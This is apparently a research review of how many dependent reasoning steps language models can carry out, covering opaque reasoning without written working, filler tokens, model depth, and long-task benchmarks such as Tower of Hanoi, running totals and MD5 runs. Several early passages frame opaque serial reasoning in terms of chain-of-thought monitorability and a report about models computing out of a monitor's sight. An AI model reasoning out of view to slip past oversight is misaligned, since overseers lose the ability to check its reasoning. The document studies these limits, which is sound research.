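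To get a more useful estimate, the researcher added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks. A commenter asked what justified the assumption, since the fitted curve predicted something else. The researcher replied that the curve gives little information when the model has solved nearly everything, and that Astra already did badly on some much shorter tasks, such as KenKen and sudoku.

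The estimate was 9.2 minutes when the imaginary tasks and every benchmark that Astra had nearly solved were excluded. This is probably too low, because it discards Astra's best results. The researcher's overall judgement was 15 to 40 minutes. On Greenblatt's nine-month trend, a model from September 2026 would have had a horizon of about 7 minutes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its own tests of frontier models in December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model AISI had tested before reached about 6 minutes. On the competition mathematics in the *Think Fast* suite, the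 median estimate for Astra was 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41), which is roughly consistent with AISI's result. Both figures could be too high if Astra's training data included some of the problems.

These horizons are for problems that Astra gets right only half the time. Requiring 80% success lowers the estimate for the whole suite from 19 minutes to about 90 seconds, even with the imaginary tasks included.

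Horizons also vary enormously between tasks. Astra's median horizon was about 90 seconds for sudoku and 15 seconds for KenKen. A person may spend most of a 40-minute mathematics problem trying approaches that don't work, and a model that recognises the right one straight away could need only a short calculation. In a hard sudoku, by contrast, each number a person fills in may depend on the last, and there may be no shortcut. Human time is therefore a poor guide to the number of dependent steps in a single pass, and a 40-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't mean that Astra performs 40 minutes' worth of human steps.

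### What filler tokens add

In theory, filler tokens add width to a computation without adding depth. In practice they helped several models, although these models had no special training in using them. The experimenters put a sequence of numbers, such as "1 2 3" and so on up to 300, after the question:

| Model and task | No filler | With filler | Counting to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% | 300 |
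| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% | 300 |
| Claude Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% | 300 |
| Claude Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% | 300 |
| GPT-6 Astra, competition mathematics | 77% | 90% | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89% | 93% | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, hash | 20% | 25% | 1,000 |

Astra's gain in mathematics grew from 2 percentage points with ten filler numbers to 12 points with 500, then levelled off. Fillers did not change its score on chains of look-ups, which was already perfect. In Greenblatt's tests, repeating the question several times worked about as well as adding filler numbers.

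Fillers add positions but no layers, so Gemini must already have had enough layers for the extra three-hop questions that it gets right with them. Without fillers, it lacked enough positions to compute in, or a reliable way to use its layers. The extra positions may let it, for example, recall several candidate facts at once or try different ways to solve a problem in parallel. The experiments don't show which of these happens.

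The same reasoning doesn't apply to the questions that models still get wrong with fillers. Some of those may really need more layers.

### Was it depth?

Astra has an unusual architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers more than once. For example, a 32-layer block that runs twice is as deep as an ordinary network of 64 layers.

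OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) cites this statement as an informal use of the concept in its title. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through text a person could read. The paper found that this depth has grown slowly in models with public weights and mostly follows the number of layers.

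If Pachocki is right, GPT-4 was at least half as deep as Astra. A network half as deep should be able to do roughly half as many look-ups, yet GPT-4 answered fewer than one in ten of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly. Those questions are harder than look-ups in a prompt because they rely on recalled facts, but it still seems unlikely that GPT-4 had too few layers for two hops. Its failures probably had more to do with what it had learned.

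A factor of two could still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate from *Think Fast* that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the time horizon. On that estimate, twice as many layers would make the horizon about six times as long, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5.5's 3 minutes and Astra's 19. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not GPT-5.5, so the statement doesn't rule this out.

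The estimate is weak evidence for such a conclusion. It comes from comparisons between open-weight models, and according to the post, these comparisons had several confounders. For instance, deeper models are often larger and may have been trained better. Extra loops would also probably help less than extra layers, according to the post.

Depth also accounts for less of the progress over a longer period. If the nine-month trend holds back to GPT-4's release in March 2023, GPT-4's horizon was a little under 20 seconds. A horizon of 15 to 40 minutes is 50 to 130 times as long. Even if Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4 and the 1.3 estimate is correct, depth explains only a factor of six. These numbers are very approximate because the calculation combines a trend in mathematics with results from a broader suite, but a factor of six is still far less than 50.

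Better training is the most likely source of the rest. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the version that has only learned to predict text, has lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) likewise finds that this ability correlates strongly with lower perplexity, and suggests that looping improves it further.

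Lower perplexity doesn't add layers, but it may mean that the model has learned shorter methods, stores facts in a form that later layers can use, or recognises more kinds of problem. Looping could also help in ways beyond adding depth, because the same stored facts become available again on each pass. Separating these effects would require running one trained model with different numbers of loops, so that its knowledge stayed the same and only its depth changed.

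## Experiments on problems that need more and more dependent steps

Once a model can write out its reasoning, its number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can take. Its accuracy still falls as problems get longer, and researchers have argued since 2023 about why. In most of their experiments, they make a problem such as multiplication larger until the model stops getting it right.

### Multiplication and familiar patterns

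In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on Einstein's puzzle about who lives in which house, and on a list problem. The list problem is to pick the numbers with the largest total without picking two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5.

"Faith and Fate" represents each calculation as a graph, with a point for every intermediate result and links to the results it depends on. The longest path through the graph gives the number of dependent steps. As the problems grew, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

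More training didn't solve the problem. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, GPT-3 was almost perfect on the sizes it had seen but still failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions had the same result, as did training it for far longer than it needed to learn the original sizes, which cost $50,000 for one run.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that models solve such problems largely by matching familiar sub-patterns. For each step in a test solution, they checked whether the whole chain of calculations leading up to it appeared in the training data. Chains that did were much more common in problems the model got right. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working with at least one mistake, perhaps because it had memorised many of the products. But the evidence about chains is a correlation, and common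 calculations may also be easy ones, such as multiplying by 0 or 1.

They also separated new mistakes from inherited ones. When calculating 7 × 49, a model that writes 7 × 9 = 64 makes a new mistake. If it carries on correctly from 64, its later results are wrong only because they inherit that mistake. Inherited mistakes were usually more common than new ones, so the models could do most single steps but rarely completed a long chain of them.

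*Faith and Fate* uses the same mathematics as the repair model to prove that long chains almost always fail. Dziri and colleagues assume that the chance of repair at each step is tiny, because a wrong intermediate result should lead to the right answer only by luck. With an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 0.01%, success on long chains falls to about 1%, compared with 95% when the repair rate is 20%. The conclusion therefore applies only to models that rarely notice and fix their mistakes.

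Newer models can multiply longer numbers than GPT-4 could. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any working, although five-digit ones were still too hard for frontier models in July. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, and every model failed at 15. Long multiplication of two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products, compared with nine for three-digit numbers. So GPT-4's difficulty with three-digit multiplication wasn't due to a fixed property of transformers. It is harder to tell whether newer models still rely on sub-patterns, because outsiders can't check which calculations appeared in their training data.

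### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Apple researchers ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used four puzzles, two of which caused most of the later argument.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

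Every model's accuracy fell close to zero once the puzzles were large enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but failed with eight. It also failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11 trips. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

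*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the models' failures on the design of the experiments. One of its objections is clearly right: the Apple team had counted river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three as failures, though these have no solution. The team's revised paper keeps only river-crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and points out that the models had mostly failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

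Not all reasoning models failed this way. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings, and it had little trouble with two or three pairs. It even solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take about 200 trips. With a boat that size, one pair can ferry each of the others across in turn, so the solution repeats the same two trips. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is much shorter but harder to find.

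Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not 13. The Apple team dropped the towers with more than 12 disks. But the limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before reaching the limit. Lawsen suggests that they may have stopped early, since one model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list, and with eight disks the models typically made an illegal or wrong move after about 40 moves.

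Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time, always from the current position. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

Lawsen also argued that models know the solution even if they don't write out every move. When asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that they know the method, but the program is short and widely published, so writing it is little evidence that a model can carry out thousands of moves itself. Much of the dispute is about whether failing to execute a known plan counts as a failure of reasoning. Systems built around models have no fixed ceiling on this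 puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a run with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves.

The revised Apple paper also rules out a simple version of the compounding-error argument. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a long list of moves offers many chances for an unlucky choice. But DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with random choices and none when the researchers made it always pick its most likely token. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with ten (after move 100), which a constant error rate per move wouldn't predict.

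### How small errors can look like a collapse

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, revisited the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication and the list problem from *Faith and Fate*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. For the Tower of Hanoi and the list problem, they gave the models a step-by-step algorithm. They also shuffled the labels on the disks so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

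They explain this by noise in attention. At each step the model should attend to only a few tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. The resulting error is a vector with *q* random components, whose typical size grows in proportion to the task's length, *c*. The model writes a wrong token if the error vector's length passes a threshold. When *q* is 2, the formula for accuracy reduces to

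1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *r* measures the amount of noise. The table compares this formula with a constant error rate per step, with both set to give 50% accuracy at length 100:

| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

As noise accumulates, accuracy stays close to perfect for a while and then drops quickly. The model works the same way throughout, but on a chart the drop can look like a sudden loss of the ability to reason.

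The formula fitted nearly every combination of task and model. The clear exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the researchers made the model follow one specific algorithm, the formula fitted those results too.

A good fit doesn't establish the cause, especially when the formula has two adjustable parameters. Raju and Netrapalli acknowledge that a version in which the noise grows with the square root of the length fits about as well. Their experiment with notation is more persuasive. They had Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial before multiplying, which turned 7869 into 7*x*³ + 8*x*² + 6*x* + 9 and labelled each digit with its place. Flash then did better than Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels may have helped Flash attend to the right digits, or the new format may have made it work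 in smaller steps. Either way, Flash could already combine the steps of a multiplication much more reliably than it had in the original test.

### One model on three tasks

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, tested five models on three kinds of task with 5 to 50 steps, making 40 attempts at each length. They didn't include any models specialised for reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall, but its results varied enormously between tasks:

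| Task | Correct at 5 steps | At 10 | At 50 | Fitted step accuracy | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating seven variables | 98% | 90% | 55% | 98.7% | 53 steps |
| Rotating and shifting a 3 × 3 grid | 58% | 25% | 10% | 92.9% | 9 steps |
| Tracking alliances among ten agents | 35% | 5% | 5% | 86.3% | 4.7 steps |

The horizons are calculated by assuming a constant error rate per step, and the estimate of 4.7 steps is the least reliable. At 86.3% accuracy per step, the model should have solved 48% of five-step alliance problems, but it solved only 35%. The real horizon must be below five steps, shorter than any task in the benchmark.

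Part of the gap comes from the size of a step. In the alliance task, each step adds an alliance or a rivalry, and the model must work out what this implies for all the other agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If the model had to check every pair and made a mistake on 0.33% of them, it would get about 86% of steps right. Five of the benchmark's steps could therefore involve more than 200 small decisions.

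Chapra and colleagues suspect an architectural bottleneck, because every model did badly on alliances and a prompt to restate all the relationships after each step made no difference. At 15 steps, Claude got none of 20 problems right with or without this instruction, but it got 20% right when the prompt marked each agent's position with a numbered slot. The sample is small, but this improvement counts against a fixed architectural limit, which shouldn't depend on how the prompt labels positions.

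Checking the written steps also lowered the scores. Across the whole benchmark, 14.5% of correct answers followed reasoning that contained an error. For Claude, the share was 8% on the variables task and 56% on the alliances task. Scoring only final answers therefore overstates how many steps a model can perform, especially on the tasks that are hardest for it.

Other benchmarks build long problems out of shorter ones. *R-Horizon* joins separate problems so that they depend on one another. *LongCoT* has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, each made up of steps that frontier models can do individually. Solving one problem takes tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%.

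*LongCoT* attributes these failures to the length of the reasoning, since each step is manageable. But scores this low don't require a hard limit. Most people would call a step manageable if a model got it right 97.7% of the time, yet that model would complete 100 such steps in a row only 9.8% of the time.

### A horizon of 19 to 31 swaps

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim of a general ceiling. In its main task, a model has to put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Across 12 models, the depth at which accuracy fell to 50% ranged from 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 31 for o3-mini. GPT-4o solved 78% of problems at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50.

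In their formula, the error rate can rise during a run. For GPT-4o, the fitted rate starts at 2% per step and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each step, so it reaches 4% by the twentieth. This gives a 50% horizon of 22 steps, compared with 34 if the rate had stayed at 2%.

Guo and colleagues think the rise occurs because attention spreads too thinly over a growing text to recover the exact state. They argue that models should hand such work to tools once it approaches the horizon. On problems deeper than 20 swaps, models with access to an exact solver got 76–94% right, compared with 17–42% for reasoning alone.

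The main evidence that this limit is architectural is that attempts to remove it barely raised accuracy. Encouraging models to reason for longer added about one percentage point, and training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 ideal solutions added 0.9 points. But training one small model on 5,000 examples can't show what larger models could learn. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the formula requires, and the researchers didn't measure the factor to which they attribute the rest. They also ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so they describe those models' horizons as lower bounds.

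In slides for a talk on the paper, Guo and colleagues say they would change their minds if a model matched the accuracy of tools beyond the horizon without using them. Lee's tests with the shell game come close, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved the 1,000-swap lists by reasoning alone. Following a list of swaps is easier than finding the right ones, but Guo and colleagues include composing rearrangements among the tasks their limit covers, so these results count against it. The range of 19 to 31 is better read as a measurement of 12 particular models on one puzzle.

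Tools don't always help as much as they did here. In *SokoBench*, Monti and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models planning software for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, and found only modest improvements. They suggest that the models may struggle to count characters and track long but simple states. If a model miscounted the squares on the map, the software would solve the wrong puzzle.

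### Counting identical items

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave more than 100 model variants an even simpler task: counting the identical items in a row such as "a, a, a". They lengthened the row until each model could no longer count it reliably.

All the models failed at lengths far below the maximum they can accept. They typically counted perfectly up to some point, then answered with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from them. Gemma 3 27B made its first mistake at 27 items and then kept answering 60. Dai and Fan found a signal inside that model that rose with the true count and disappeared when the answers went wrong. They compare this to counting on fingers, in that the model eventually runs out of a limited set of internal states.

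Reasoning variants often used several times as many tokens as their ordinary counterparts, with little or no improvement, probably because identical items don't show a model its position in the sequence. To keep a written tally, the model has to track which "a" it has reached, and it can fail at that as easily as at counting.

This ceiling probably has little to do with dependent steps, since counting doesn't have to be serial: a threshold circuit of constant depth can do it. Length alone doesn't explain the ceiling either. GPT-5.4 mini counted worse when it also had to solve a reasoning or coding problem than when the prompt contained irrelevant code of the same length.

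### Why the ceilings differ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fitted horizons differ by a factor of 11 across tasks within a single benchmark. This is evidence against a universal step limit for transformers, which would make a given model fail after about the same number of steps on every task. The Apple team found a similar gap when it let the model reason at length, with Claude making up to 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river crossing.

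Choosing a step can be much harder than carrying it out. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas the block-stacking puzzle used by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple required the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find. A count of moves doesn't reflect this difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that familiarity matters too, since large river-crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web.

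A mistake can also spread further in the alliance task, where one wrong relationship can change what the model infers about many other agents. In the variables task, an error in one variable may leave the other six intact, and the model can look back at an earlier assignment.

A universal limit might still exist in some smaller unit, such as basic operations or bits of information per step. But the ceilings also shift when the underlying problem stays the same. Labeling digits helped models multiply, and using numbered slots helped them track alliances. Dai and Fan found that changing the repeated letter or the punctuation between items changed how far several models could count, sometimes with almost no change in the number of tokens.

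All of these benchmark results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they say little about where the newest models fail.

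## Experiments on long runs of simple steps

Researchers measure execution separately from planning by telling the model exactly what to do at each step and giving it every fact it needs. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that a patient person could do by hand.

### Keeping a running total

The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the user names one or more words. The model looks up their values, adds them to the total so far, and replies with the new total:

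| Word | alarm | coach | doubt | cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 88 | −31 | −64 | −32 |
| Total | 88 | 57 | −7 | −39 |

One step is one look-up and one addition. The experimenters can lengthen the task by adding turns or by naming more words in each turn.

They measured both task accuracy and turn accuracy. Task accuracy requires a run with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is right, even if it started from a wrong total. For example, a model that wrongly writes 58 after "coach" and then −6 after "doubt" has failed the task, but it got the "doubt" turn right because −6 is the correct update from 58.

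Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs with one word per turn and had to answer immediately. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

Larger models lasted for many more turns, even though the prompt contained all the knowledge they needed and accuracy on the first turn was already almost perfect. Greater knowledge therefore doesn't seem to explain their advantage. Sinha and colleagues suggest that large networks may contain redundant circuits whose errors average out. They tried to imitate this averaging by sampling many answers per turn from Gemma 3 12B and taking the most common one, but it helped only slightly.

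They also tested the parts of a step separately. Models were almost perfect at long series of either look-ups or unrelated additions. When they had to add given numbers to a running total, their accuracy fell slowly, and it fell faster when they also had to look the numbers up. So the errors came from keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. The cause may have been the growing length of the text or the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was equally long in every condition, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

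Both explanations were partly right. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, which is self-conditioning. Self-conditioning may arise because models learn to continue a text's existing pattern, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

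Increasing model size fixed only the first problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse as the share of errors in it rose.

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models that have a thinking mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. It isn't clear why, but their developers trained them with rewards for correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The chat format also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reason afresh at each turn. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step, with the old reasoning left in the history, still self-conditioned, so writing out steps is not enough by itself.

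Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first but filled its context window sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better. This fix suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

Reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of error in the context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong draft solutions to a problem, told them to check the drafts, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On ten hard competition problems, one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's score from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's score barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. A wrong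 draft may do more harm than a wrong total because it gives the model a whole approach to copy.

A correct history can help. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) had four models carry out randomly generated Turing machines, one transition per message. They stopped each run at the first mistake, so the history never contained one. The models did better with the full history than with only the machine's current state. Together with the results on recent turns, this suggests that what the history contains matters more than how long it is, at least at these lengths.

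Lima and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, their best model, fell below 25% accuracy from 60 transitions onwards. They describe this accuracy as the chance of a correct transition, but their formula gives the share of runs that are still free of mistakes. For a quarter of runs to reach 60 transitions without a mistake, a model needs to get about 97.7% of individual transitions right.

### Many steps in one turn

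Sinha and colleagues also looked for the largest number of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With reasoning, the best models of 2025 differed enormously:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Error rate per step, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
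| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column uses the formula *p*^*t* and counts only errors that remain in the final total, because a model can correct other errors while it reasons.

Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so in principle a model could learn to do it in one pass. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which constant-depth circuits probably can't multiply in general. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. Written reasoning again helped greatly. But the failure at two matrices is weak evidence about depth, because a single product already takes eight multiplications and four additions.

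### Which part of a step fails

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 8B keep a ledger for 400 steps with thinking switched off, and scored three parts of each step separately. Each message contained a record with a four-character code, two numbers and a random token. The model had to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code had appeared before, it had to reply with only the count and a duplicate mark. Repeats came 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps after the original. The model's own answers, right or wrong, stayed in its history.

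The counter never failed in 20 runs on each of two machines. On the first machine, errors in processing the current record stayed below 0.5% per step with no clear trend, but the error rate for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, measured up to each run's first such error.

But the task had also become harder. The model missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier about as often in the second half (4 of 100) as in the first (7 of 120). Most of the late errors were either missed repeats from 150 or 300 steps earlier (28 of 160) or new codes wrongly marked as duplicates (39, compared with one in the first half). A late step involves comparing the code with hundreds of earlier ones, so step accuracy can fall even if the model is working as well as before. The error rate also rose in runs with no earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning probably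 isn't the whole explanation, although this check rests on only five late errors per machine.

Serval then inserted a block of text before each message. Irrelevant prose made the counter fail in all 20 runs on both machines but had no clear effect on how well the model processed the current record. A block listing the codes seen so far cut duplicate errors by about three quarters on the second machine, but it also made the counter fail in every run, typically by step 18.

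To test whether the model would notice a wrong count, Serval changed the counter in one of the model's past answers to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never recounted the records, though they were still in the context. This differs from self-conditioning because the later additions were right and only the starting point was wrong.

When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. Reminders also prevented every counter error in a 200-step test with irrelevant prose. Without them, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs, and with neutral text of the same length in place of the reminders, it failed in 19 of 20. When the model received only a single reminder, after the first error, just 4 of 15 runs then stayed correct to the end. In the repair model, *r* was close to zero without reminders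 and close to 1 with them. However, an outside program supplied the correct count, and the experiment covers only one small model and a counter that goes up by one each time.

### A run of 196 tool calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether a model could carry exact numbers through a calculation with much less room for error. The calculation was MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit code called a digest. MD5 updates four 32-bit numbers in 64 rounds, and a mistake in any round almost certainly changes the digest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to run the algorithm by calling small programs, with three calls per round and four more to start and finish. The programs did the arithmetic, so the model only had to make the calls in order, copy the numbers from one call to the next, and rearrange them after each round.

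With the main provider, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced no digest because the model looped, the model stopped early, or the researchers aborted a development run. If these count as failures, the success rate is 20%.

The result is consistent with the formula, although Pai and Xian present it as evidence against the compounding-error argument. A 62% success rate over 196 calls requires 99.76% accuracy per call, and a 20% success rate requires 99.2%. Both accuracies seem plausible for copying numbers.

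The places where runs failed fit the formula less well. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, the second half of one of the algorithm's four 16-round blocks, and no successful run did. Independent errors wouldn't keep occurring in the same place. The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. In a harder version, copies of the same model replaced the programs and voted on each result. Voting removed most of the arithmetic errors, and most of the remaining failures came from the copy that had to carry the numbers.

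Runs usually collapsed within the first 12 to 24 calls if the system deleted the model's reasoning from earlier calls. Moving that reasoning into ordinary messages didn't help. This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 results, where thinking models did well without their old reasoning. The results probably differ because the models were trained on different formats, so deleting old reasoning is not a good general rule.

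### How the results compare with constant accuracy

In Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, 15 models carried out arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps that the prompt spelled out in full. Their results depart from the formula in the opposite direction from the other two experiments in this table:

| Experiment | Shorter run | Longer run | Longer run predicted by *p*^*t* |
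|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, Qwen3 32B | Nearly perfect at 1 turn | Below 50% within 15 turns | 86%, if first-turn accuracy is 99% |
| Ledger, runs with no duplicate errors | 65% at 200 steps | 5% at 400 steps | 42% |
| Arithmetic procedures, average of 15 models | 63% at 5 steps | 20% at 95 steps | 0.02% |

Long runs succeed less often than the formula predicts if step accuracy falls during the run, whether because of longer text, self-conditioning or harder late steps. The same is true if a few steps are much harder than the rest. Suppose a model always gets 99 steps right but gets the hundredth right only 10% of the time. Its average step accuracy is 99.1%, which would give 40% success if every step were equally hard, but only 10% of runs succeed.

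In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces on a line have to change places. They gave the models the optimal strategy and asked for one move at a time. On larger puzzles, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. Majority voting didn't help on those moves because the samples agreed on the same wrong answer. Different models had trouble with different moves, which suggests that the cause is what each model has learned rather than the puzzle itself.

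Variation between runs has the opposite effect. The 20% in the table is an average over strong and weak models and over easy and hard arithmetic. Models scored about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, so the easy runs keep the average up after the hard ones have failed. Serval's results with Qwen3 32B may be another example. Five of its 20 runs failed within 25 steps, and six completed all 400 without failing. With a constant error rate low enough for six runs to finish, only one or two would have failed so early.

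Some mistakes also have no effect on the answer. Panda and colleagues found that seven of the ten models that usually showed their work reached a correct answer despite a wrong intermediate step in 12–20% of examples. The formula is better at predicting when the first mistake occurs. The share of steps completed before the first mistake fell from 89% in five-step procedures to 28% in 95-step ones. A constant error rate of about 4% per step would give 25% for the 95-step procedures.

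Models can also do better on long runs than the formula predicts because they can recover from errors. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tasks that reward step-by-step work, but ordinary models recovered more often on the logic benchmark LogiQA2. So a model's recovery rate, like its step accuracy, depends on the task.

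### What these tasks leave out

Giving the model a plan removes a major source of failure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs in four domains by agents (models that act through tools). Planning errors and memory problems, such as forgetting earlier information, made up a growing share of failures as tasks got longer. Sinha and colleagues accordingly describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

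They also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to judge from written descriptions whether one mistake had led to another.

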